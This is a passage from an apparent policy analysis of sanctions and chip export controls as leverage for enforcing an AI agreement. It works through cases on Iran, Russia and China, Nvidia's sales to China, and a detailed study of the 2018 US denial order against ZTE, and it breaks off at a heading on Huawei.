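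*Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and Bergeijk, 2013) found that losing oil income considerably damaged Iran's economy and pushed the country towards more democratic institutions. The political effect was statistically significant only in the first two years, and it turned negative after six to seven years. In the earlier working paper, the effective period was two to four years.

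Because the models follow a single country, the fading cannot come from weak targets dropping out of the sample, so the study is better evidence for adaptation than a comparison of many sanctions. But the models do not measure whether Iran would have met the senders' main demand, which concerned its nuclear programme. A government could become more democratic without ending uranium enrichment, or the reverse.

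The link to sanctions is also indirect, because the models draw on past changes in oil income, many of which came from world prices, a revolution and the war with Iraq. The models trace the effects of a single shock, from which oil income may recover by itself, whereas a boycott would keep pushing it down. Part of the fading could therefore come from how the models represent a boycott. The exact turning points are also very uncertain, since there are only 48 years of data.

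Iran's later concessions fall within the early window if we count from the oil embargo. The EU's embargo took full effect in July 2012, and Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme about 16 months later, in November 2013. But the UN had imposed sanctions since 2006, and the United States had imposed various measures since 1979. In June 2013, Iranians had also elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, who campaigned on improving relations with the West. Krustev and Morgan found this kind of domestic change more important in long disputes.

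### Chips for Russia

Russia had years of practice adapting to sanctions before the West cut off its chip supply. Western governments imposed financial and trade sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Djankov and Su cite an estimate by Crozet and Hinz that these sanctions cost Russia $53 billion in exports by the end of 2015, or 7.4 percent of what it would otherwise have sold. Exports to Asia then grew strongly. Russia also built its own payment card network, which made it less vulnerable when Visa and Mastercard left in 2022.

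Early in 2022, American officials warned that if Russia invaded Ukraine, it would lose its supply of advanced technology, including foreign-made chips that depend on American tools or software. Russia invaded on 24 February, and the United States announced the export controls the same day. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan introduced their own restrictions.

The threat did not deter Russia, and the ban did not stop the trade. Dealers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere bought Western chips and resold them to Russian customers, who paid more and waited longer. Ukrainian and Western investigators have found such chips in Russian missiles and drones. This third-country route left Russia with a continuing cost in higher prices, but one small enough for a government at war to bear.

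The lack of a concession may be due more to selection than to adaptation. Moscow was willing to accept severe sanctions from the beginning, and it seems very unlikely that perfect enforcement of the chip ban alone would have made it withdraw. Better enforcement would have helped with denial by making weapons harder to build.

The case is also an imperfect guide to AI chips. Many of the chips in missiles are cheap, common parts that distributors sell by the thousand, and a suitcase can hold enough for many weapons. An AI developer needs thousands of expensive processors from a handful of designers, plus servers and networking equipment. Smugglers have moved AI chips into China, though, so a cutoff would still depend on tracking where chips end up.

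### China's home-made chips

Adaptation is easier to see in the case of the October 2022 restrictions on China. Washington named no concession that would end them, so Chinese companies could not wait for a settlement and had strong reason to look for alternatives. They stockpiled foreign chips, bought versions that American rules still allowed, and ordered more from Chinese designers, above all Huawei.

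It is difficult to measure how far this has replaced foreign supply. Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it sells, so analysts estimate its output from factory capacity and component supply. Market share is easier to quote but can mislead. Suppose a country buys a million AI chips a year, 50,000 of them home-made. A cutoff then reduces imports from 950,000 to 100,000, while domestic output triples to 150,000. The home-made share rises from 5 to 60 percent, although the country gets only a quarter as many chips. If each home-made chip has half the computing power of an imported one, the computing power the country adds each year falls by 82 percent.

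The share can also change for political reasons. It rises when Washington forbids a sale, even if Chinese factories produce no more than before, and when Beijing tells companies not to buy foreign chips that Washington allows, as it did in 2025. A better measure of adaptation would compare the total performance of Chinese-made chips delivered each year with what Chinese companies would buy if they could import freely.

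This kind of adaptation is slower than Russia's because China's manufacturers lack ASML's most advanced machines and a factory takes years to build and improve. Foreign chips also improve in the meantime, so a Chinese chip that matches today's foreign model may be well behind when it reaches customers. A chip cutoff therefore imposes both kinds of cost from the numerical example. The target spends heavily at first to build an industry, and it bears a further cost every year that its own chips are fewer or worse than those it could have imported.

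The force of a threat to withhold chips depends on the second cost, because the target cannot recover the first. Every improvement in China's domestic chip supply lowers that second cost. Washington cut China off in 2022 without offering a way back, which gave Beijing a reason to make much of the adjustment before any AI agreement existed. A state that still buys its chips freely abroad would have more to lose from the same threat.

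## What does a cutoff cost the side that imposes it?

A state that buys most of its chips abroad is a good customer, so the sender's firms would lose sales in a cutoff. The target might also retaliate against the sender's other industries. If these losses would be large, the target has reason to doubt that the sender will go through with the cutoff. If the sender does so anyway, accepting the losses shows that it cares a great deal about the dispute.

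### How the cost changes what the target believes

Suppose the target thinks the dispute could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to the sender, with every value equally likely. Suppose also that the sender carries out its threat whenever the dispute is worth more to it than the cutoff costs.

| Cost of the cutoff to the sender | Chance that the sender carries out its threat | Average value of the dispute to senders that do |
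|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 6 |
| 5 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 9 |

The target can reasonably ignore a threat that would be expensive for the sender to carry out. If the cutoff comes anyway, the target learns that its opponent is unusually determined, which may make it more likely to concede. The evidence for both effects is weak. Morgan and Kobayashi found some support for threats working less often when they would cost the sender more, and none for expensive sanctions working better once imposed.

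A threat that would hurt both sides can still work, but the target must believe that the sender will carry it out if the target refuses and hold off if it complies. If the threat succeeds, the sender's exporters lose nothing. James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can show beforehand that it is serious. It can "sink" costs by spending money that it won't get back whatever happens, or "tie its hands" by arranging to suffer if it backs down. Losing exports does neither, because the sender loses them only if it follows through. A government could sink a cost by setting aside money to compensate its chip firms, which would also make the cutoff easier to carry out. It could tie its hands with a law that starts the cutoff automatically, so that its leaders would have to repeal the law in public to avoid acting.

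Mertens notes in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* that suspending foreign aid saves the sender money. But stopping exports costs private companies money from the first day, and those companies have lawyers and lobbyists who can oppose the cutoff.

### Pressure from the sender's own firms

McLean and Whang (2014) argue in *Designing foreign policy* that voters expect their government to respond to a foreign dispute, so leaders impose sanctions to look competent. Once a government announces sanctions, companies that trade with the target press it to choose measures that spare them. In the TIES data, they found that public pressure made sanctions more likely, while interest groups that benefited from the relationship with the target made costly measures less likely.

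If they are right, a target should worry less about whether sanctions will come than about whether they will hurt, and in the terms of Hovi and colleagues' game, it should expect lenient sanctions. Voters may not do much to offset the companies' influence, since a recent survey experiment cited by Mertens found that the public wants sanctions most when it expects them to cost little.

Companies can also influence the terms on which a government relaxes a restriction. In December 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. A congressional committee later questioned Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter. According to the committee's summary, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions for these sales. Nvidia asked Alibaba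 and ByteDance for comments, and Teter presented their position on a call with American agencies. Companies in the country that the conditions were meant to constrain could therefore comment on the draft, though it is not clear whether the department accepted any of their changes.

A government remains under pressure after choosing its measures, because it must still decide how strictly to police its own firms. Bapat and Kwon (2014), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, modeled this decision as a game and tested the model's implications on TIES data. If a government enforces its sanctions, its firms may lose business to foreign competitors. If it enforces them loosely, its firms stay competitive but the target feels less pressure. In the model, sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sender's firm has a moderate share of the target's market.

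A rough calculation, much simpler than their model, shows why a middling market share could be best. Suppose a fully enforced cutoff deprives the target of the share of its supply that the sender's firm provides. Suppose also that the chance of enforcement starts at 100 percent and falls by one point for every point of market share, because the firm has more to lose. If the firm has 10 percent of the market, the government enforces the cutoff 90 percent of the time, and the target's expected loss is 9 percent of its supply. If the firm has 90 percent, the government enforces the cutoff only 10 percent of the time, and the expected loss is again 9 percent. At a share of 50 percent, the expected loss is 25 percent.

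Bapat and Kwon also conclude that senders tend to impose sanctions only when conditions do not favour success. Similarly, in Morgan and Miers's game, the easier targets have often yielded before sanctions begin.

In their model, the main danger to the sender's firms comes from foreign competitors. No company in a third country is ready to take over Nvidia's business in advanced AI chips, since Taiwanese and South Korean firms make parts of the same product. The competitor that would gain most from a cutoff of China is Huawei, a firm in the target country. Chipmaking machines fit the model better. An American toolmaker that had to leave China while its Dutch and Japanese rivals stayed could lose customers to them, so a joint cutoff would be easier for Washington to enforce.

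American enforcement of chip rules has had gaps. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on an American export blacklist. It also reports that American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia decided in October 2025 to block sales to the company, but Teter said he may not have told Nvidia's customers in South-east Asia, so some of them may have continued to supply it. A target that sees such cases may expect some chips to get through a future cutoff too.

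### Retaliation

A target can also impose sanctions of its own, which researchers call countersanctions. Existing datasets do not record whether one sanction is a response to another, so Mertens looked in TIES for cases in which the target sanctioned the sender within 365 days of the sender's first measures, counting each member of a coalition as a separate sender. In the main analysis of just over 1,000 imposed sanctions, targets imposed countersanctions 73 times, or about 7 percent of the time. The United States was the sender in 20 of those cases.

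The risk of countersanctions depends heavily on the relative size of the two economies. Mertens estimates a 1 percent chance when the sender's economy was more than a hundred times larger than the target's, and about 12 percent when it was less than a third as large. Interpolating gives roughly 9 percent for economies of equal size. Weaker senders were also less likely to carry out their threats, which suggests that fear of retaliation makes some governments back down.

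Support from an international organization greatly reduced the estimated risk of retaliation, keeping it below 2 percent whatever the sender's size. Mertens attributes this partly to legitimacy and partly to the target's fear that other members will join in. In 2015 the World Trade Organization authorized Canada and Mexico to impose over $1 billion in trade sanctions on the United States, and the United States did not retaliate, although its economy was almost seven times larger than theirs combined.

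Organizations might simply support sanctions in disputes where retaliation was unlikely anyway. Mertens tried to allow for this by estimating support and retaliation together, and the result held. A further test compared the same pairs of countries before and after sanctions. Weaker senders still clearly benefited from an organization's support, but the benefit for senders in general was no longer statistically significant.

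In that last test, threats that the sender never carried out produced no detectable rise in sanctions by the target. A successful threat therefore seems to spare the sender both lost exports and retaliation.

Mertens's estimates probably understate the risk in a dispute with China. The data end in 2005, when China's economy was much smaller, and they measure power by economic size, which does not capture control of particular materials well. On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted the use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). An obvious countermeasure would be to reinstate China's controls on exports to the United States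 of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. China had suspended these controls for a year, and Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that the ministry extended the suspension only until 27 January 2027.

Beijing can also punish companies for obeying American rules. *China-Risiko* (2026), an article on a German investor website, describes a warning that three US government departments issued in December 2026 about six new Chinese decrees. The departments say one decree allows sanctions on foreign states and firms that threaten China's supply chains, another bans cooperation with foreign laws that China considers improper, and a third allows challenges to foreign companies' rights in their chip designs. If the departments are right, a chip cutoff could also be expensive for companies that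 sell no chips but have factories or customers in China.

### What a chip cutoff would cost

In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value after their Chinese customers came under US export controls. They also found declines in the suppliers' profits, employment and bank lending, and no evidence that the suppliers had made up for this by building new relationships at home or in friendly countries. The $130 billion is a one-time fall, not an annual loss, and it includes whatever investors feared about future restrictions.

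In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia, without warning, that it would need a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. A threat with a deadline would have let it run down its stock first, but a warning also gives the target time to stockpile chips (see the previous section).

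China has since become a much smaller part of Nvidia's business. In its financial year to January 2025, the company sold about $17 billion of products there, or 13 percent of its revenue. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its licensed sales of data-centre chips to China were $2.4 billion, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), or about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion total revenue Nvidia reported.

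Even 2 percent may overstate the loss while chips are scarce. A company with more orders than it can fill can offer a withheld chip to another buyer, or use the factory capacity to make that buyer a different one. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports opposing views of the November rule on foreign data centres. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, or 10 to 14 percent at the latest quarterly rate. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said it would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of demand. She had good reason to reassure investors, but her argument is sound as long as the backlog lasts. The sender's cost would return if demand fell, so the same threat would be more credible during a shortage.

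Foreign suppliers would bear a small part of the loss from a cutoff limited to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's gross margin that quarter was about 75 percent. If the chips it sold to China earned that margin, they cost about $600 million to make, and TSMC, the South Korean memory makers and other suppliers shared that money. In a shortage, these firms could also fill other orders instead.

A cutoff that included chipmaking machines would be much more expensive and would divide the cost differently. In their 2025 financial years, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each made roughly a third of their revenue in China. ASML made a similar share of its 2025 machine sales there, and Japan's Tokyo Electron made about 40 percent of its revenue there in the year to March 2025. Chinese factories use many of these machines to make older kinds of chips, so a narrow cutoff could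 leave much of this business alone. A broad one would require the Dutch and Japanese governments to accept losses at least as large, in proportion, as the American toolmakers' losses.

### Do continued sales preserve leverage?

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that the United States should keep selling AI chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the market. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, said in January 2026 that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Neither man was talking about coercion, but their remarks suggest an argument about it. A government can threaten to withhold only what its firms would otherwise sell. As long as Chinese developers write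 their software for Nvidia's chips, switching is expensive for them, and Chinese chipmakers lose customers whose revenue and feedback would help them improve.

Suppose a country wants 100 units of computing power a year. If the sender keeps selling to it, the country's own production starts at 20 units and grows by 10 percent a year, and imports cover the rest. If the sender stops, local producers get more money and customers, so production starts at 30 units and grows by 35 percent a year.

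| Year | Home production if sales continue | Imports the sender could still cut off | Home production after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 3 | 24 | 76 | 55 |
| 5 | 29 | 71 | 100 |

In the fifth year, a sender that kept selling can threaten to take away 71 percent of the country's supply, while a sender that stopped at the beginning has nothing left to withhold. Keeping that leverage means the country acquires 500 units over the five years instead of about 300. People who want to hold back Chinese AI development see those extra 200 units as the whole problem.

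The argument for selling also assumes that imports slow home production. Beijing can prevent that by subsidizing its chipmakers and limiting imports, and it has done both. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery of the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. If home production in the example rose from 30 to 100 units whether or not the sender kept selling, continued sales would give the country more computing power and still leave the sender with no leverage by the fifth year.

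Also, the more Nvidia earns in China, the harder it will lobby against a future cutoff, and the less China has to fear from a threat. By McLean and Whang's reasoning, a government that allows chip sales so that it can later threaten to end them should expect its exporters to weaken whatever restrictions it eventually imposes.

The case for selling is stronger if an AI agreement caps computing power, because sales within the cap would give each state only what the parties had already agreed it could have. The sellers would still need the buyer to keep importing. A government that expects to be threatened has a good reason to pay more for chips made at home, and the Chinese government already seems willing to do so.

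### When a cheap threat is also an empty one

When a sender sells almost nothing to the target, carrying out a threatened cutoff costs both sides almost nothing. The direct trade in AI chips between the United States and China seemed close to this point in the summer of 2026. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported Kessler's July testimony to Congress that only a very small quantity of AI chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Nvidia's August forecast to investors assumed no data-centre revenue from China.

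Nvidia's licensed sales to China then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that the August forecast covered. The Straits Times reports that the American government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, so companies had permission to sell far more than they delivered. If Nvidia's chips sold for $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought 80,000 to 96,000 of them, about a tenth of the number approved. On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company's $130 billion forecast for the following quarter again assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China.

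Direct sales leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Jefferies' forecast for the November rule, $44 billion to $62 billion a year, is about five or six times Nvidia's direct sales to China at their latest rate. The comparison is rough because it sets a bank's forecast against actual sales, but it suggests that Chinese companies depended on American chips much more than the export figures showed. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Washington has already restricted this access, so it can no longer threaten to do so, though it could offer to restore it.

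An offer could make a later threat stronger. If the United States promised China better chips than the H200 in return for keeping an agreement, China would have more to lose by breaking it. Nvidia would also have more to lose, so doubts about whether Washington would act might return. In a shortage, Nvidia loses less because it can sell the withheld chips to other waiting customers, while a Chinese developer still can't buy equivalent chips from another company. A threat to withhold chips is therefore most likely to be both believable and painful when world demand exceeds what TSMC can make. Even then, the United States could face retaliation, and a lack of gallium could make the shortage worse.

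## What did the 2018 order against ZTE show?

ZTE makes phones and mobile network equipment. In 2018 it was China's second-largest telecommunications equipment maker and could not build most of its products without American chips and software. That April the US Commerce Department cut off that supply. Less than four weeks later ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped, and in June it agreed to pay a billion-dollar fine, replace its management and admit compliance monitors chosen by the department. The case is well documented because the department published its orders and ZTE had to keep its shareholders informed.

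### A penalty held in reserve

In December 2010 ZTE signed contracts to build phone networks in Iran with American parts, which US law barred it from sending there. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions*, ZTE shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licences between 2010 and 2016. It planned to hide its role by having "isolation companies" supply the parts. ZTE paused the sales after Reuters reported on them in 2012, then resumed them while under investigation. It told its lawyers that the sales had ended, and 13 employees removed the evidence from its databases. ZTE also made 283 illegal shipments to North Korea, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017).

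In March 2016 the Commerce Department put ZTE on its Entity List, which meant that suppliers needed a licence to sell it American goods. The Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty* reports that the listing led ZTE to negotiate. The restriction never took full effect, because the department gave ZTE a temporary licence and kept extending it, as Reuters reported in Fortune's *China's ZTE Will Pay Almost $900 Million in U.S. Sanctions Case* (2017).

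In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. It had to pay $892 million, and the Commerce Department suspended the other $300 million for seven years. The department also suspended a seven-year denial order, which would bar ZTE from receiving any goods subject to US export rules. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, said both penalties would take effect immediately if ZTE stepped out of line.

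Like a suspended prison sentence, a suspended penalty is set in advance, and the regulator can impose it after a violation without starting a new case. The threat against ZTE was clear by Kleinberg's standard, since ZTE had its obligations in writing and knew what the sanction would be. It was also easy to issue and needed no new law. But despite what Ross said, the settlement allowed the department to activate the penalties without requiring it to, so the department had not tied its hands in Fearon's sense.

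### Reprimands and bonuses

ZTE had told the government in November 2016 that it was disciplining employees involved in the illegal sales. In July 2017, four months into its probation, it wrote again to say it had done so. The two letters covered 39 employees. On 2 February 2018 the Commerce Department asked for a status report on them, including their pay and bonuses.

ZTE then admitted that the letters were false. It had not sent the promised reprimands until about a month after the department's request. All but one of the employees at issue had received their 2016 bonuses, though ZTE had promised to cut some of those bonuses by 30 to 50 percent. Three people named in the July letter had belonged to the team that destroyed evidence.

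On 13 March the department proposed activating the suspended penalties. ZTE replied that lying on purpose would have been irrational, since a denial order "would effectively destroy the Company" and lying had only spared it from sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. This argument has some force. If skipping the discipline was worth $10 million to ZTE and a denial order would cost it $5 billion, lying would have been profitable only if the chance of the order was below 0.2 percent.

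ZTE's managers may have thought the chance was that small. They had deceived investigators for years, and when Washington restricted their supplies in 2016, it let the goods keep flowing. Or perhaps nobody weighed the company's interest, because the people who decided on bonuses were protecting colleagues who had followed orders. ZTE (2018) said it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and trained over 65,000 employees, so parts of the company seem to have taken the settlement seriously. The department refused to wait for ZTE's internal investigation to settle the question. In the order published in the Federal Register (2018), it replied that ZTE had taken illogical risks throughout the case and that the company's reasons did not matter.

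The suspended order therefore failed to make ZTE tell the truth. It may have done more to stop shipments to Iran and North Korea, since the department did not accuse ZTE of any new ones after the settlement. The records don't show whether ZTE stopped because of the suspended order, the guilty plea or the court-appointed monitor.

### Cut off in April, closed by May

The department activated the denial order in full on 15 April 2018, to last until 13 March 2025. It did this instead of collecting the $300 million because it reasoned that a company that had not reformed after an $892 million penalty would not reform for a third of that sum. The order barred anyone, in any country, from supplying ZTE with goods exported from the United States and subject to US export rules. According to the Wiley law firm's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018),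 it covered even common off-the-shelf parts.

ZTE halted trading in its Hong Kong shares on 17 April. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) stated that "the major operating activities of the Company have ceased". ZTE added that it still had enough cash, so a lack of parts and technical support had caused the stoppage. ZTE had known for a month before the order that a cutoff was possible, but that was evidently too little time to stockpile parts or find other suppliers.

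The order also hurt an American supplier. Acacia Communications, which made optical parts, had earned about 30 percent of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, and its shares lost about a third of their value on the day of the announcement.

### Trump's intervention

Chinese officials raised the order with an American trade delegation that visited Beijing in early May. On 13 May, four days after ZTE's filing, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business quickly. He said too many Chinese jobs had been lost and that he had told the Commerce Department to get it done. The next day he pointed out that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies, and linked the matter to the trade deal he was negotiating with China and to his relationship with Xi.

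Ross denied any link to the trade talks. But Gillison (2018), in *US, China reach $1.4 bn ZTE deal*, noted that the agreement came days after Beijing had reportedly offered to buy more American goods. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, later wrote in his memoir that Xi had told Trump he would owe him a favour. Trump's posts are better evidence than either, since he wrote them before the settlement and had no obvious reason to invent the connection.

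If he did trade the order for something, he got little visible in return. American tariffs on Chinese goods and China's retaliatory tariffs took effect on 6 July, a week before ZTE's ban ended. Later that month, the American chip designer Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of the Dutch firm NXP because Chinese regulators had not approved it.

### The June settlement

ZTE and the Commerce Department signed a new agreement on 7 June 2018. News reports variously gave the fine as $1 billion, $1.4 billion or $1.7 billion, and all three figures are right in some sense. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* set a total Commerce penalty of $1.761 billion, but that included $361 million ZTE had paid in 2017 and $400 million that would stay in a bank account unless it broke the terms. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.)

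| Penalty | Amount | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, 2017 | $430.5 million | ZTE paid it |
| Treasury Department, 2017 | $100.9 million | ZTE paid it |
| Commerce Department, 2017 | $361 million | ZTE paid it |
| Commerce Department, 2017, suspended | $300 million | Lapsed under the 2018 agreement |
| Commerce Department, 2018 | $1 billion | ZTE paid it |
| Commerce Department, 2018, suspended | $400 million | In escrow during a ten-year probation |

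Without the lapsed $300 million, the penalties come to $2.29 billion.

The other terms interfered more in how ZTE was run than the 2017 terms had. ZTE had 30 days to replace its entire board and dismiss every executive at or above the rank of senior vice president. For ten years it had to pay for a special compliance coordinator, chosen by the department, with at least six staff and full access to personnel and records related to export compliance. It had to let American officials carry out checks in China on how it used American goods, outside the usual arrangement between the two governments. The department also imposed a new ten-year denial order, suspended for as long as ZTE complied, and ZTE gave up any right to appeal if the department activated it.

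The $400 million fixed a weakness in the earlier settlement. Under the 2017 terms, the department would have had to collect the suspended $300 million from a company it might have just put out of business. Under the 2018 order, an American bank held the money and would release it when the department ordered it to. The department could also take all or part of the money without cutting ZTE off, so it had a believable way to respond to a minor breach. The monitors addressed a different weakness, which was that the department had discovered the false statements only when it asked for pay records.

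The department lifted the April order on 13 July, after ZTE paid the $1 billion and put the $400 million in escrow, so a ban meant to last seven years lasted 89 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) confirmed that a new breach could cost ZTE the escrow money and bring back the ban for ten years. Ross had said when he announced the deal, "We still retain the power to shut them down again," according to Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

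### The attempt to restore the ban

Many members of Congress thought the settlement too lenient and cited intelligence warnings that ZTE threatened national security. The Express Tribune reported in June that the Senate was about to vote on a defence bill with an amendment that would block the deal. The Senate passed the bill on 18 June by 85 votes to 10. Wiley's *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018) reported that on the day the ban ended, lawmakers of both parties were still backing legislation to restore it. But the House version of the bill did not include the amendment, the White House lobbied against it, and negotiators dropped it in late July. The final law, which Trump signed in August, only barred federal agencies from buying equipment from ZTE and Huawei and from contracting with companies that used it.

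The amendment to restore the ban would have shown that Congress was willing to bear the cost of a cutoff. But ZTE had already met the terms for ending the ban, so restoring it would have shown other targets that they couldn't rely on getting relief by complying with the Commerce Department. Libya seems to have had a similar fear about complying with sanctions in the 1990s.

### Leverage, retreat or a sensible settlement?

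People who think the case proves American leverage can point to the speed and size of the concessions. A company that had lied to investigators for years replaced its leadership, paid $1 billion within five weeks of the new order and let American-appointed monitors into its offices. The case passes even Pape's strict test, because nothing else explains the concessions as well. ZTE had doubted that Washington would act, or had not considered it, and then learned that it would, much as Hovi and colleagues expect of targets that yield to imposed sanctions. The concessions are more striking because Trump had already promised publicly to get ZTE back into business, which should have weakened the department's bargaining position.

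Others see the case as proof that the United States will not sustain such a sanction. The order included no condition for ending it early, and the department had justified it by calling ZTE "incapable of being, or unwilling to be, a reliable and trustworthy recipient" of American goods. That is a reason to deny ZTE the goods, and a fine does not address it. Four weeks later the President overruled the department, citing the loss of jobs in China. The next target of a chip cutoff could conclude that the cutoff would be short if its government appealed to the White House. Peterson's finding, described earlier, that backing down weakens later American threats suggests this worry is reasonable.

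On a third view, the department ended the cutoff because it had got what it wanted, as coercion requires. A bankrupt ZTE could not have paid, changed its behaviour or shown other companies the value of obeying the rules, and American suppliers would have permanently lost a customer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) described the purpose as modifying ZTE's behaviour.

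The answer depends on whether the department would have offered similar terms without Trump. The new agreement records that the department let ZTE make a further submission after the April order, so it had not closed the matter entirely. But the agreement gives no date for this, and the department's published orders before 13 May give no sign that it meant to lift the ban. The terms of the settlement fit the third view well, but its timing is hard to explain without Trump's involvement. Both make sense if Trump decided that there would be a deal and the department then used the cutoff to make it expensive for ZTE.

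Whether Washington settled because ZTE met its terms or because Xi asked matters less than it seems for a government considering a later cutoff, because a target watching from outside could not tell which it was. That target would have learned that the United States was willing to impose a devastating cutoff, and that the President might bargain it away for reasons unrelated to the violation. A government that wants to show the same willingness without suggesting that the cutoff is open to such bargaining could publish the conditions for relief when it imposes the cutoff, which the April order did not do.

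### ZTE since 2018

ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018, roughly the size of the new fine, and its revenue fell by about a fifth. It then recovered. In the first nine months of 2025 it had revenue of 100.5 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *ZTE Faces Renewed US Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025), although its profit was a third lower than a year earlier.

The monitoring started late. The agreement gave the department 30 days from 8 June to choose the coordinator, but the department did not announce its choice, the former federal prosecutor Roscoe Howard, until August (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018). In October the judge overseeing ZTE's guilty plea ruled that the false statements about bonuses had also violated its court probation, and extended the probation by two years. He let it expire in March 2022, although he found that ZTE had violated it again in a matter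 involving visa fraud.

The Commerce Department has not announced any new export violation by ZTE since the settlement, and it has not activated the second denial order, which it can do until June 2028. This is modest evidence that the new arrangement worked better than the old one. The audits are not public, so a minor breach could have been settled quietly, but a serious one would have been hard to hide from monitors with that much access. ZTE may also have behaved better because it had new managers or because it had seen that the department would act, and there is no way to separate these effects in this case.

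In December 2025, Freifeld and Lynch (2025) reported in *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* that ZTE was negotiating with American authorities over old allegations of foreign bribery. The Standard's *China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US* cited a source who put the possible cost at $2 billion or more. Rubenfeld (2025) reported in *ZTE in 'ongoing communications' with US DOJ over foreign bribery allegations* that ZTE had confirmed the talks with the Justice Department and said it would defend its rights. By late 2026 neither side had announced a settlement. Bribery is not an export violation, but the 2018 agreement also requires ZTE to comply with its criminal sentence, and probation normally forbids further crimes. If ZTE paid bribes during its court probation, the Commerce Department might have grounds to activate the order.

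*FCC Wants To Fine Covered Chinese Cos. $188K* (Dreid, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, proposed fining ZTE and another Chinese company, Hytera, just over $180,000 for allegedly failing to disclose all their corporate identities. The fine is small and the commission has yet to prove its case, but the allegation again concerns what ZTE tells regulators.

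### A company is an easier target than a state

The cutoff threatened ZTE's existence. No chip cutoff would do that to a large state, which, unlike ZTE, has other industries and time to adapt. A company can also hold out if it is strong enough. Huawei fought charges over similar dealings with Iran until a jury convicted it in November 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026).

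The demand was also narrow. ZTE had to obey export rules, tell the truth and change its managers. The settlement required no concession from Beijing, such as giving up a policy or a weapon, and it benefited Beijing by saving a major employer. A state that had broken an AI agreement, by contrast, would have to give up something it had judged worth the risk of a cutoff.

The monitoring would also be harder to copy. A government can require a foreign company to admit inspectors as a condition of doing business, but a great power would probably see inspectors chosen by its rival as a violation of its sovereignty. Even ZTE, with its survival at stake, kept the right to withhold Chinese state secrets when the department asked for information, though it had to list the documents it withheld and ask Beijing for permission to release them. In a dispute over a military AI programme, the withheld documents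 would be the most important ones.

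## What have threats to cut off chips achieved since ZTE?

Thirteen months after it cut off ZTE, the Commerce Department restricted sales to a much larger Chinese company, Huawei. Several governments have since restricted chips or the software and materials needed to make them. Useful points of comparison among these episodes are whether the sender made a demand the target could meet, whether it threatened the cutoff before imposing it, what the target did, and whether the sender reversed course.

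### Huawei

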